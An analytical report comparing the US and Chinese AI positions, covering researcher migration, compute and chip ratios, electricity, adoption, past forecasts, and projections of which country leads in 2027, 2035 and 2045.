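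### Who leaves and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 researchers in a sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

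With only 100 people, the true figure could be anywhere from 79% to 92% from sampling error alone. Even at 79%, most stayed through a period of visa delays, espionage cases and the pandemic. But the study design misses people who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang think people not coming is the larger risk for the US, and the rise in Chinese retention from 57% to 69% supports their view.

The Business Times' *归国者* cites an analysis by The Economist of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, in which the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This apparently much higher rate of return is compatible with the 87% because The Economist's group includes people who went home as soon as they graduated, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already at American institutions in 2019.

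Johnston and Zegart found in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile researchers ended up in China. That figure is a poor measure of the general flow of researchers between countries, because contributors to a Chinese company's papers are the people most likely to live in China.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) gives a widely quoted ratio of 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025 for every one person who had made the opposite journey. If 1,250 of the tracked researchers in the US come from China, about 40 people went the other way. China has only about 125 tracked researchers whose first degree is from another country, so it is plausible that 40 of them are American. The ratio therefore probably counts Americans who moved to China and leaves out Chinese researchers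 who came home, since those with a first degree from China are classed as home-grown. It shows that China attracts few foreigners, but doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return.

The few who return can matter a great deal. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot, made Kimi K3. The Business Times also reports that Wu Yonghui left a vice-presidency at Google DeepMind for ByteDance and that Zhou Hao left Google's Gemini team for Alibaba. People like these bring knowledge of how a frontier laboratory works, which a headcount does not measure.

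### Pay, staff and compute

Sources disagree about how much less Chinese AI laboratories pay than American ones. Qian says they pay roughly an eighth as much. Ma, in an interview reported by InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), says Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. The two may be describing different jobs. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao, in an article carried by The Business Times, that big Chinese companies were offering 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $400,000) for management posts. That is competitive with an ordinary American technology job but far below what senior staff at OpenAI or Anthropic can get, largely in shares.

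Staff numbers differ even more. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. DeepSeek is a small company, so a comparison with ByteDance would show a narrower gap.

Much of this follows from the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China's talent gap stems from its compute gap. Rhodium Group explains that a lab with few chips runs fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less, and ambitious people go where they can test their ideas. Forecasters who give China separate credit for chips and talent may therefore count the same change twice. If China solved its chip problem, more of its researchers would probably stay or return, rather than continuing to leave for better places to work.

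China's larger research workforce could affect the ranking more if the compute gap narrows. At the growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months. If China's workforce made its algorithms 1.5 times as efficient as American ones, that would be worth 1.9 months (ln 1.5 ÷ 0.213), far too little to close the gap in 2027. If the compute ratio had fallen to 2 to 1 by 2035, the American lead would be 3.25 months, and the same efficiency gain would remove more than half of it.

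Talent could therefore decide a close contest in 2035 or 2045, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. American policy could increase talent's effect. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* warns that the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not show in the data yet, because most of the researchers in Ma and Yang's study chose where to study years ago. China is also making it harder for its citizens to leave. InfoCom reports new rules that let Beijing keep citizens in the country for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national technological security. The rules could keep some researchers in China but may discourage others from returning.

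### Why more electricity doesn't mean more compute

China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the US. The ten-to-one ratio overstates the difference in usable power because much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce electricity only part of the time. But China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the US has none.

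China has plenty of spare power for data centres. Rhodium Group finds that most Chinese coal plants run well under half the time, and estimates that China could supply 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, more than double what it projects for the US. Qian objects that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of it, but these objections are weak because neither shows that China lacks spare power.

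Qian's stronger point is that China lacks the chips to use this power. A country's compute is limited by whichever runs out first, chips or electricity. Dylan Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2028, about a ninth of the 280 gigawatts Rhodium thinks it could supply in 2030. Adding 50 gigawatts in both 2029 and 2030 would take far more chips than China's factories are likely to make. Even then, it would reach only 130 gigawatts, less than half of what Rhodium thinks it could power, so doubling its electricity supply would not increase its compute.

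Abundant power lets China run worse chips than a country short of power could. According to Rhodium, Huawei's best system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power, so 280 gigawatts of Chinese hardware would do the work of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's. Patel equates 50 Chinese gigawatts with 20 American ones, which implies the same factor. To get the same computing power, China would also have to make two or three times as many chips.

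### Will American power run short?

China's electricity surplus would matter more if the US had chips it couldn't power. Rhodium Group calls energy and transmission the main binding constraint on AI data centres outside China. American developers wait in long queues to connect to the grid, manufacturers of generating equipment have large backlogs, and permits take years. Rhodium expects these problems to limit new supply until 2030. After that, advanced nuclear, geothermal and better storage could ease them.

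The first argument against electricity being a binding limit is that it makes up a small share of the cost of compute. A megawatt of compute running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700,000 at an illustrative price of $80 each. Patel puts the annual cost of the compute at $10 million to $15 million. If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost would rise by only about a tenth. American AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other user, and can pay for gas turbines or batteries on site when a grid connection would take too long.

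Patel's forecasts imply well over 100 gigawatts of AI capacity in the US in 2028, so they also assume that American companies will find enough power. Rhodium projects less than 140 gigawatts for the US in 2030. If Patel is right, American companies will come close to that figure about two years early.

The record so far favours Patel. America's share of new AI compute is rising, which would be surprising if a lack of power were already diverting chips to other countries. But money can't shorten every queue, and it won't necessarily change the minds of residents who oppose a data centre.

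Electricity is very unlikely to change which country leads in 2027. It could in 2035, but only if China makes chips in very large numbers and American construction stays blocked. By 2045, the US will have had time to build almost any kind of power plant, so a shortage then would reflect political choices more than today's backlog.

### Putting AI to work

The "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by about the end of the decade. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. A factory with one AI camera might count, so China could meet them without much effect on productivity.

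Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that adoption is China's real aim and that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. This was a reasonable reading of 2025, but priorities can change quickly. Rhodium thinks Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, has made frontier AI more urgent for Beijing, because China can't repair flaws that only American models can find.

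China's clearest lead is in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots installed in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the US. It was the first year that Chinese suppliers made most of the robots installed in China. China also dominates parts for humanoid robots. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing the Chinese components in Tesla's Optimus would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Most industrial robots still repeat fixed motions and use little AI, so installation counts are a better measure of manufacturing strength than of AI adoption.

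Chinese models are popular abroad too. They were downloaded more than 2 billion times in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for open models. That was 41% of all downloads, compared with 31% for American models. Downloads are a rough measure because an automated system may fetch the same model many times. But companies do use these models to save money. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' routine work to Chinese models.

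This popularity earns Chinese developers very little money for frontier development. A company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers may pay Moonshot nothing, which leaves Moonshot with no revenue from that use to spend on chips. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, which would bring in money but make the models less attractive.

Direct comparisons of how many firms use AI are unreliable because national surveys ask different questions. Many firms get AI through business software delivered over the internet, so sales of that software offer indirect evidence. Rhodium finds 37 American vendors of such software with annual revenue above $1 billion and no Chinese ones. It adds that this gap could become an advantage for China, whose firms have fewer old systems to protect and could go straight to cheap tools written by AI.

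### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known argument that adoption matters more than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies (those useful in many industries, such as electricity and computing) widely over several decades than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry.

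One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but the US spread machine-based production across more industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the US because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that the US stayed ahead because it applied computers more widely and trained more people who could use them.

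Ding has argued that diffusion is China's weakness, although his theory might seem to favour the country. In his 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", the country ranked about 14th on average for its capacity to innovate and about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. He pointed to the slow adoption of cloud computing and industrial software, and compared China with the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overrate its economy.

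The business software figures still fit his view, but the robots and the growing supply of trained researchers who stay in China count against it. His rankings also predate "AI+" and the spread of cheap Chinese models, so they are better evidence of a weakness China had around 2020 than of one it will have in 2035.

Even if Ding is right, his theory explains economic power, not which country will be ahead when AI research becomes automated. His cases took decades. A country could spread AI through its economy better than any other and still have the second-best models.

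### Rhodium's eight layers

Rhodium Group's August 2026 index measures present strength more broadly. It uses market shares to score China and a bloc it calls the G7+ from 0 to 4 on each of eight layers of the AI economy. The G7+ includes the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Rhodium's verdict | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
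| Critical raw materials | China dominant | Leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | Power for 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Monopoly on chip-design software |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | US firms outspent Chinese ones 10 to 1 in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | China behind on performance, ahead on open-model downloads |
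| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Nearly 90% of new undersea cables from 2020 to 2024 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | More consumer electronics than all other countries combined |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | Every business software vendor with revenue above $1 billion but one |

Counting the rows makes the contest look closer than it is. Semiconductors and cloud infrastructure determine how much compute a developer can use, while undersea cables have almost no effect on who trains the best model. The parity rating for models also combines adoption with performance, and American models perform better.

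The index measures what each side supplies, while Ding's theory is about how widely an economy uses the technology. China could make most of the world's smart devices and still get less from AI than countries that import them. Rhodium also treats the G7+ as a bloc, but the US depends on its partners in several of the layers where the bloc is strong. Rhodium thinks only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

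### Do these advantages reach the frontier?

Qian and Rhodium appear to disagree about how much all this matters. Qian, writing in December 2026, thinks Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Rhodium thinks a fixation on chips and models hides the layers where China could win in the 2030s. They disagree mostly because they ask different questions. Qian asks about a slowdown of some months, while Rhodium asks who will supply and shape the AI economy of 2035. On the evidence above, Qian is right about her question. Rhodium's answer depends, as Rhodium itself says, on whether Chinese firms keep their access to foreign markets.

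Rhodium and Qian disagree substantively about data. Rhodium suggests that robots and connected devices could produce data that improve Chinese models, which would then make the devices more useful. Qian doubts that raw data give China much of an advantage. Chinese developers and their foreign rivals train on largely the same internet, and only about 1.1% of its pages are in Chinese. Recent progress has depended less on raw data than on specialised training tasks, which Chinese laboratories still buy from abroad. Her argument is convincing for models that write code or do research. Factory data could still help with robots, and might matter at the frontier if a late intelligence explosion depended on mass-producing chips and machines.

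A forecast for 2035 or 2045 should therefore weigh deployment mainly by how much it adds to chip production and to the money available for compute. Deployment can also reduce the compute available for research. Rhodium points out that AI agents need large cloud data centres, so until China has enough chips, its best laboratory can't use the ones that serve "AI+".

China's control of raw materials could affect the frontier sooner, by slowing American construction. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips, and refines nearly all of two rare earths used in most high-performance magnets. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open on average, so the US and its allies are unlikely to end this dependence before the 2030s.

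## Checking earlier forecasts of Chinese and American leadership

People have been forecasting which country will lead AI for about a decade, so some of their deadlines have already passed. Forecasts for 2035 rest on the same kinds of evidence, such as counts of researchers, patents and chips, and checking the old forecasts shows which of these were reliable. New forecasts can also be compared with the simple prediction that an American model will still be the best a year later, which has been right every time since 2023.

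### How to score a vague forecast

Most of these forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong as written. Scoring them fairly requires deciding, before looking at the outcome, what the forecaster probably meant by "leading", when the deadline falls and which conditions apply.

Forecasts that use words such as "probably" also need a number before they can be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If "probably" means 60% to 80% and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster scores between 0.36 and 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always gets.

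The reasons need a separate mark. A forecaster can be right by luck, or wrong because people acted on the warning.

### Forecasts from 2017 and 2018

China's State Council published its AI development plan in July 2017. The plan set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (translated in Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). Many Americans read these targets as a forecast.

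China has met the 2025 goal, since it leads in industrial robots and downloads of open-weight models, though leading in "some" applications is a low bar. The 2030 goal is still open. The State Council was optimistic because China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and had plenty of data and a huge market. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, key equipment, core algorithms and enough top researchers, and this part of its assessment has held up better than the strengths it listed.

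Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, made a bolder case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. China Daily reported that he expected China to have a slight lead within five years. He granted that the US was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but thought that published ideas would reach Beijing within hours. In his "Age of Implementation", as Fortune (2018) describes it, competent engineers with a lot of data would matter more than brilliant researchers.

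In a slide deck, *The Era of AI* (2020), Lee named computing power as one of five things AI needs, but it was not among the six Chinese advantages he listed. Capital was, based on investment in 2017. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups that year, but only 11.3% the year before, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018). Lee also had a stake in the outcome, since his slides valued his firm's AI start-ups at more than $20 billion.

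Lee's five-year forecast period ended in September 2023, when GPT-4 was six months old and no Chinese model would match it for another eight months. His prediction failed badly as a forecast about the best model, but he was thinking mostly about products. *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement* (Barrett, 2018) quoted him in November 2018 as saying that the race was about who could implement AI better, not who could invent better. As a forecast about implementation, his prediction has had mixed results, because China is ahead in robots and behind in business software.

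Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who later worked on diffusion, reached a different answer from much the same evidence. His index scored each country by averaging its shares of the world total for four drivers of AI.

| Driver | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

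Ding used the table to test the claim that China's data would outweigh everything else. He found data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States (his figures give about 5.2 times). He also thought data might become less important, and that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time "if it happens at all".

This was a measurement of conditions in 2018 with no deadline, so it was a safer claim than Lee's. The measures were also crude, using the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data. But Ding's ranking was correct, and he was right to doubt that China would catch up quickly in hardware.

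### How Washington came to see a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the 2017 plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Technology companies soon found those fears useful. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

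The most influential forecast came in March 2021, in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, advised Congress and the president. Its report warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* observed that senior policymakers in both parties already held similar views. Harvard's Belfer Center (2021) made a similar forecast for several technologies.

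The commission's warning shouldn't count as a failed forecast. The decade it covered doesn't end until 2031, and the trends did change, partly because of the commission's own advice. It recommended that the US and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of both that equipment and advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, was among the officials behind those controls, according to Transformer.

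However, the controls can't explain the whole American lead, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before they took effect. The controls may have delayed the Chinese response, but the US had already pulled well ahead while the commission's "current trends" still held.

The commission recognised that chips mattered but underestimated private investment. It wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The five largest American cloud companies are investing about 24 times that amount this year.

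After ChatGPT's release, officials increasingly believed that AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would dominate the others. Transformer doubts that China was racing to build AGI, because its "AI+" plan doesn't mention AGI and Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's compute. The Wire China makes much the same case, but the two articles aren't independent, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both the Wire China piece and the research behind Transformer's.

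If they are right, China has lagged so far partly because of its priorities, and the record is weaker evidence of what would happen if Beijing made frontier AI its main goal.

### "Years behind", then "caught up"

ChatGPT reversed the conventional view. Many people now put China two or three years behind, and Schmidt himself gave that figure in an interview in May 2024. The evidence for an American lead had looked overwhelming in May 2023, when GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point gap means voters would prefer GPT-4 about 85% of the time. Arena listed few Chinese models then, so the real gap was probably smaller.

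By Epoch AI's count, a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in the month of Schmidt's interview, 14 months after GPT-4's release, so his estimate was about twice the measured lag. The forecasters who said "years" were right that chips and research experience gave the US a large lead, but they underrated how quickly a follower can move once it knows what works. Lee saw this more clearly, although the delay was months, not hours.

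Opinion then shifted again, this time toward China. In August 2024, the American technology think tank ITIF wrote in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up. Five months later, DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited R1 as proof that the order had been a handicap. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

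That was a reasonable impression of R1, which was about four months behind by Epoch's rule, but it was a poor forecast. China's lag had fallen from 14 months to four between May 2024 and January 2025, an average of 1.25 months per month. At that rate, China would have taken the lead by the end of April 2025. Instead, its lag grew to more than eight months by the end of the year.

Even people who reject the idea of a race accepted claims of parity. An article in The Wire China describes Zhipu's GLM-4, released in early 2024, as matching Western frontier performance, but in Epoch's data no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until months after that release.

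### Which evidence misled forecasters

Papers and patents have been the least reliable guides to which country leads. By Ding's account, China passed the US in the volume of AI research in 2014, yet twelve years later its models are still behind. China filed six times as many generative AI patents as the US between 2014 and 2023, according to ITIF's *China ‘Closing Gap’ With West In AI* (2024). By 2024 it received over 74% of the world's AI patent grants and the US 12%, in Stanford figures reported by Futurism. Patent counts are a poor measure of frontier capability partly because the leading laboratories keep many of their best methods secret.

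Forecasts that relied on China's data advantage went wrong because the technology changed. Lee's argument suited the AI of 2018, when companies trained narrow systems on records of what their customers bought, watched or said. Language models learn mainly from text that developers in both countries can collect, so China's enormous stock of mobile payment records lost most of its relevance to frontier AI.

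The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes the same argument about data from factory robots instead of mobile payments. Lee's case shows that forecasters should require evidence of better models before they count more data as an advantage.

Forecasters who underrated the importance of chips expected China to take the lead too soon, while those who underrated how quickly China could follow American advances expected it to stay years behind.

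Chips matter so much now because current methods benefit from enormous amounts of compute, but later methods may not. A forecast for 2045 that considers only chips could look as dated as a 2018 forecast that considered only data.

### Solar panels and electric cars

China has overtaken established leaders in other industries. It made almost no solar cells in 2000, was the largest producer by 2008, and now has more than 80% of world capacity at each main stage of production. Electric cars took longer. The government began a large subsidy programme in 2009, and BYD first outsold Tesla in battery-electric cars over a full year 16 years later, in 2025.

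Advanced chips resemble these industries in some ways. The Chinese state is willing to fund years of losses, and export controls have given domestic chipmakers a large home market with few foreign competitors. But Chinese solar companies could buy complete production lines from Western suppliers, while Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines. Making an advanced chip also takes more than a thousand main processing steps, compared with roughly ten for a solar cell. Slightly less efficient solar panels still sell well if they are cheap, but an AI developer with worse chips needs more of them, more power and better connections between them.

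Cars also show that a change of technology can help a latecomer. Chinese companies trailed German and Japanese ones in petrol engines for decades, then moved ahead with the switch to batteries. A new kind of AI hardware could give China a similar opening, though this is a stronger reason to expect a change in leadership by 2045 than by 2035.

The comparison depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the export controls of October 2022, China would overtake in 2030 at the pace of solar and in 2038 at the pace of electric cars. But counting from 2014, when China set up a national chip fund, it would have overtaken by 2022 at the pace of solar. The pace of electric cars counted from 2022 best fits the forecasts for Chinese EUV machines, most of which fall between 2035 and 2044.

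Solar and cars are also industries in which China succeeded. China launched its C919 airliner programme in 2008, but the plane did not carry paying passengers until 2023 and still uses imported engines. Advanced chips depend on many specialised foreign suppliers, so they are more like airliners than solar panels.

### What this means for 2035 and 2045

The failed forecasts by Lee and others are weak evidence that China won't lead in 2035. The deadlines that have passed were set at most about eight years ahead, and most were much closer. The longer forecasts, from the State Council and the commission, have not come due. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI leadership nine or 19 years ahead.

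The record justifies less confidence in any one model of the race. Forecasters missed a decisive factor in roughly half of these cases, and the surprises have favoured both countries, with large language models helping the US and fast-following helping China.

One way to allow for this is to estimate the chance that the model leaves out something decisive, and use even odds in that case. Suppose a projection based on compute gives the US an 80% chance of being ahead. If the chance of a decisive omission is 50% for 2035, the adjusted figure is 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). If the chance of an omission is 75% for 2045, the adjusted figure is about 58%. These inputs are illustrative, and even odds may overstate China's chances in 2035, when much of today's American advantage could remain. The same adjustment should apply to a projection that gives China 80%.

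## Estimating who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045

China can catch up in compute only if its stock of chips grows faster than America's. The time this takes is:

years until parity = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(relative growth)

Relative growth is China's yearly growth factor divided by the American one. If American compute doubles in a year while Chinese compute triples, relative growth is 1.5. The table applies three illustrative rates to the 16-to-1 ratio between leading laboratories and the 7-to-1 ratio between countries.

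| Relative growth | Years to parity from 16 to 1 | Years to parity from 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Counting from December 2026, parity would come between late 2029 and 2039. It would never come if American compute kept growing at least as fast as China's, as it is now. Dylan Patel's estimates of the capacity each country added in 2022 and 2026 imply that the ratio of China's new capacity to America's fell by about 30% a year. Chinese chipmaking may be losing ground too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

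The formula also gives the relative growth needed for the leading laboratories to reach parity by a particular date. It would have to average 1.36 for nine years to reach parity by the end of 2035, or 1.16 for 19 years to reach it by the end of 2045. But Chinese factories will probably keep the country's share of new compute low until about 2030. If the ratio is still 16 to 1 at the end of that year, parity by 2035 would require relative growth of 1.74 for five years. With American compute doubling every year, Chinese compute would have to multiply by about 3.5 every year. Parity by 2045 would require relative growth of only 1.2.

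China could take the lead in models before it matches US compute. If fast-following halves the lead that compute implies, a 2-to-1 compute advantage leaves the US less than two months ahead, and a good idea or a delayed release could reverse that. China's yearly additions of compute would also overtake America's before its total stock did. In the example where US compute doubles each year and China's triples, this would happen about 1.7 years earlier, giving forecasters some warning.

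### Why would a lead shrink with time?

One reader of Forethought's note on timelines objected that it hardly explains why the US should lose its lead just because AI takes longer, and asked whether Forethought attributed that lead to luck. The objection is a good one, because if both countries' compute grows at the same rate, a US lead of 16 to 1 in compute will still be 16 to 1 in 2045. China's models have also stayed about seven months behind since 2023, with swings in both directions.

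Luck, or regression to the mean, explains part of the expected decline. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an upheaval, such as a new kind of AI or a financial crash, that gives the US and China equal chances of leading. The chance that the US leads after n years is then 50% + 50% × 0.95ⁿ, which is 98% at the end of 2027, 82% in 2035 and 69% in 2045. With a 10% yearly chance of an upheaval, the figures are 95%, 69% and 57%. The US's chance never falls to 50% in this model, so a forecast that China is at least as likely to lead in 2045 needs another reason.

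Chip self-sufficiency is a better indicator. Part of the American lead comes from rules that stop Chinese companies from buying chips they could afford, and those rules will matter less as Chinese factories improve. However, self-sufficiency only removes a limit on China's growth. China could make all its own chips on older machines and still have far fewer than the US.

China also has the larger industrial base. Rhodium Group expects China to keep its advantage in production capacity and home market size, and thinks no single Western country can match it. China can keep this advantage without American levels of productivity because it has four times as many people. But the US makes chips with its allies, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that together they already produce more than half of the world's output, so industrial scale favours China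 much less if they stay allied.

The most convincing answer is that if AI research is still not automated in 2044, AI has probably improved more slowly than today's investors expect. American companies would then be more likely to have earned disappointing returns and cut their spending on chips. Suppose Chinese compute grows 1.5-fold a year throughout. If American growth slows from 2-fold to 1.2-fold a year, the ratio of Chinese to American compute switches from falling 25% a year to rising 25% a year.

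This is close to Patel's argument that China could pull ahead if American data centres earn only middling returns. That argument is weaker if the delay has another cause. For example, governments might agree to slow AI down while American companies continue to earn plenty from their existing models.

### The case that leads compound

If returns stay high, extra years could help the US. In March, Patel estimated that Anthropic was renting $13 billion to $14 billion of compute a year to support $20 billion of annual revenue, and that this compute had taken about $50 billion of investment to build. At the same proportions, ten times the revenue would require about $500 billion, nearly five times what China's four largest cloud companies are spending in 2026. As long as revenue continues to fund chips on that scale, relative growth stays below 1 and a later date means a larger American lead.

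The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises a larger version of this possibility by asking whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. In the first, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper comes from an administration that promotes American AI dominance, and the analogy does little to show that China will fall behind. China already builds and uses AI on a large scale, so it could be among the countries that pull away.

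Forethought offers a more precise mechanism. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Forethought represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

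Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant that sets the speed. Under this equation output becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation can only describe a limited period. If one economy starts at twice the size of another, it is three times as large halfway to the date when its output would become infinite, and 11 times as large nine tenths of the way there.

Forethought isn't confident that this would let one country outgrow all others. If a country had less than half of world output, the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with one another. Countries that are behind could also copy technologies that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.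 It acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

This argument applies mainly after AI has automated most work. It gives a reason to care who is ahead then, but very little reason to expect a lead in 2026 to grow or shrink over the two decades before that.

### Software first, factories later

Forethought also expects the date to matter for a reason that doesn't depend on the compute ratio changing. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, improving chip designs and making more chips. Better software can run on existing chips within days, while a new chip factory takes years to build. An early intelligence explosion would therefore favour the country that already has the chips, while a later one would favour the country that can add them fastest.

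The first half of this argument is fairly strong. In a software explosion, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, past returns to research suggest a good chance that this loop would sustain itself, though they may be too low for that. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built the most complete model that 80,000 Hours knows of. In March 2025, he estimated that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and could compress as many as ten.

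A short head start could then become a large gap. If the US started its explosion 6.5 months before China and progressed at three times the old pace, it would make 19.5 months' worth of progress before China began. At ten times the old pace, it would make more than five years' worth.

Chips would also limit how much the AI researchers could achieve. The AI Futures Project models a case in which AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times as large, with every member as good as the best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments. Nobody has observed anything like this, but if the model is roughly right, the country with more chips would have a large advantage, although the same bottleneck would slow the software explosion.

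The second half is weaker because it requires several things to be true together. One is that a late explosion would depend on hardware. Forethought reasons that if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, automation will arrive late and progress afterwards will be slow. That makes sense if technical difficulty causes the delay. But a war or a long pause could also delay automation. The software loop would then start in 2045 with far more chips than in 2027, and the explosion could be faster than an early one.

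China would also have to be better than the US and its allies at expanding chip production. The forecasts for Chinese EUV machines make this believable for the long scenario and doubtful for 2035. Forethought also expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the US, even if the US leads in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Industrial capacity in allied countries would count towards the American side if, for instance, German factories followed instructions from American AI systems.

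Finally, faster production would have to outweigh any head start. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it entered the intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before the others and nobody attacked or blockaded it. People leak, spy and copy at a human pace, so a country whose AI systems were making discoveries much faster could stay ahead. The reader conceded that the outcome depends on how much manufacturing a country needs before robots can build more robots. If it needs very little, a large industrial base gives China only a small advantage.

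If each of these three conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the others, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all three hold (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The mechanism is a reason to raise China's chances in 2045, but it is too uncertain to make China the clear favourite.

### What the scenarios assume

In the scenario *AI 2027*, China stays three to six months behind the US through 2028, although the US has five times as many chips. The AI Futures Project gets this result by assuming that China concentrates its compute. It estimated that in 2024 the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected those shares to last through 2027. In the scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and puts chips equal to 10% of the world total into one national project. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, at most twice as many as the Chinese project.

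If China could do this, it would change the crossover calculation more than years of faster chip production. At a relative growth of 1.5 times a year, narrowing the ratio from 16:1 to 2:1 would take five years. But Beijing has so far made no concerted attempt to pool the country's chips, and Chinese models are six to seven months behind, slightly outside the scenario's range.

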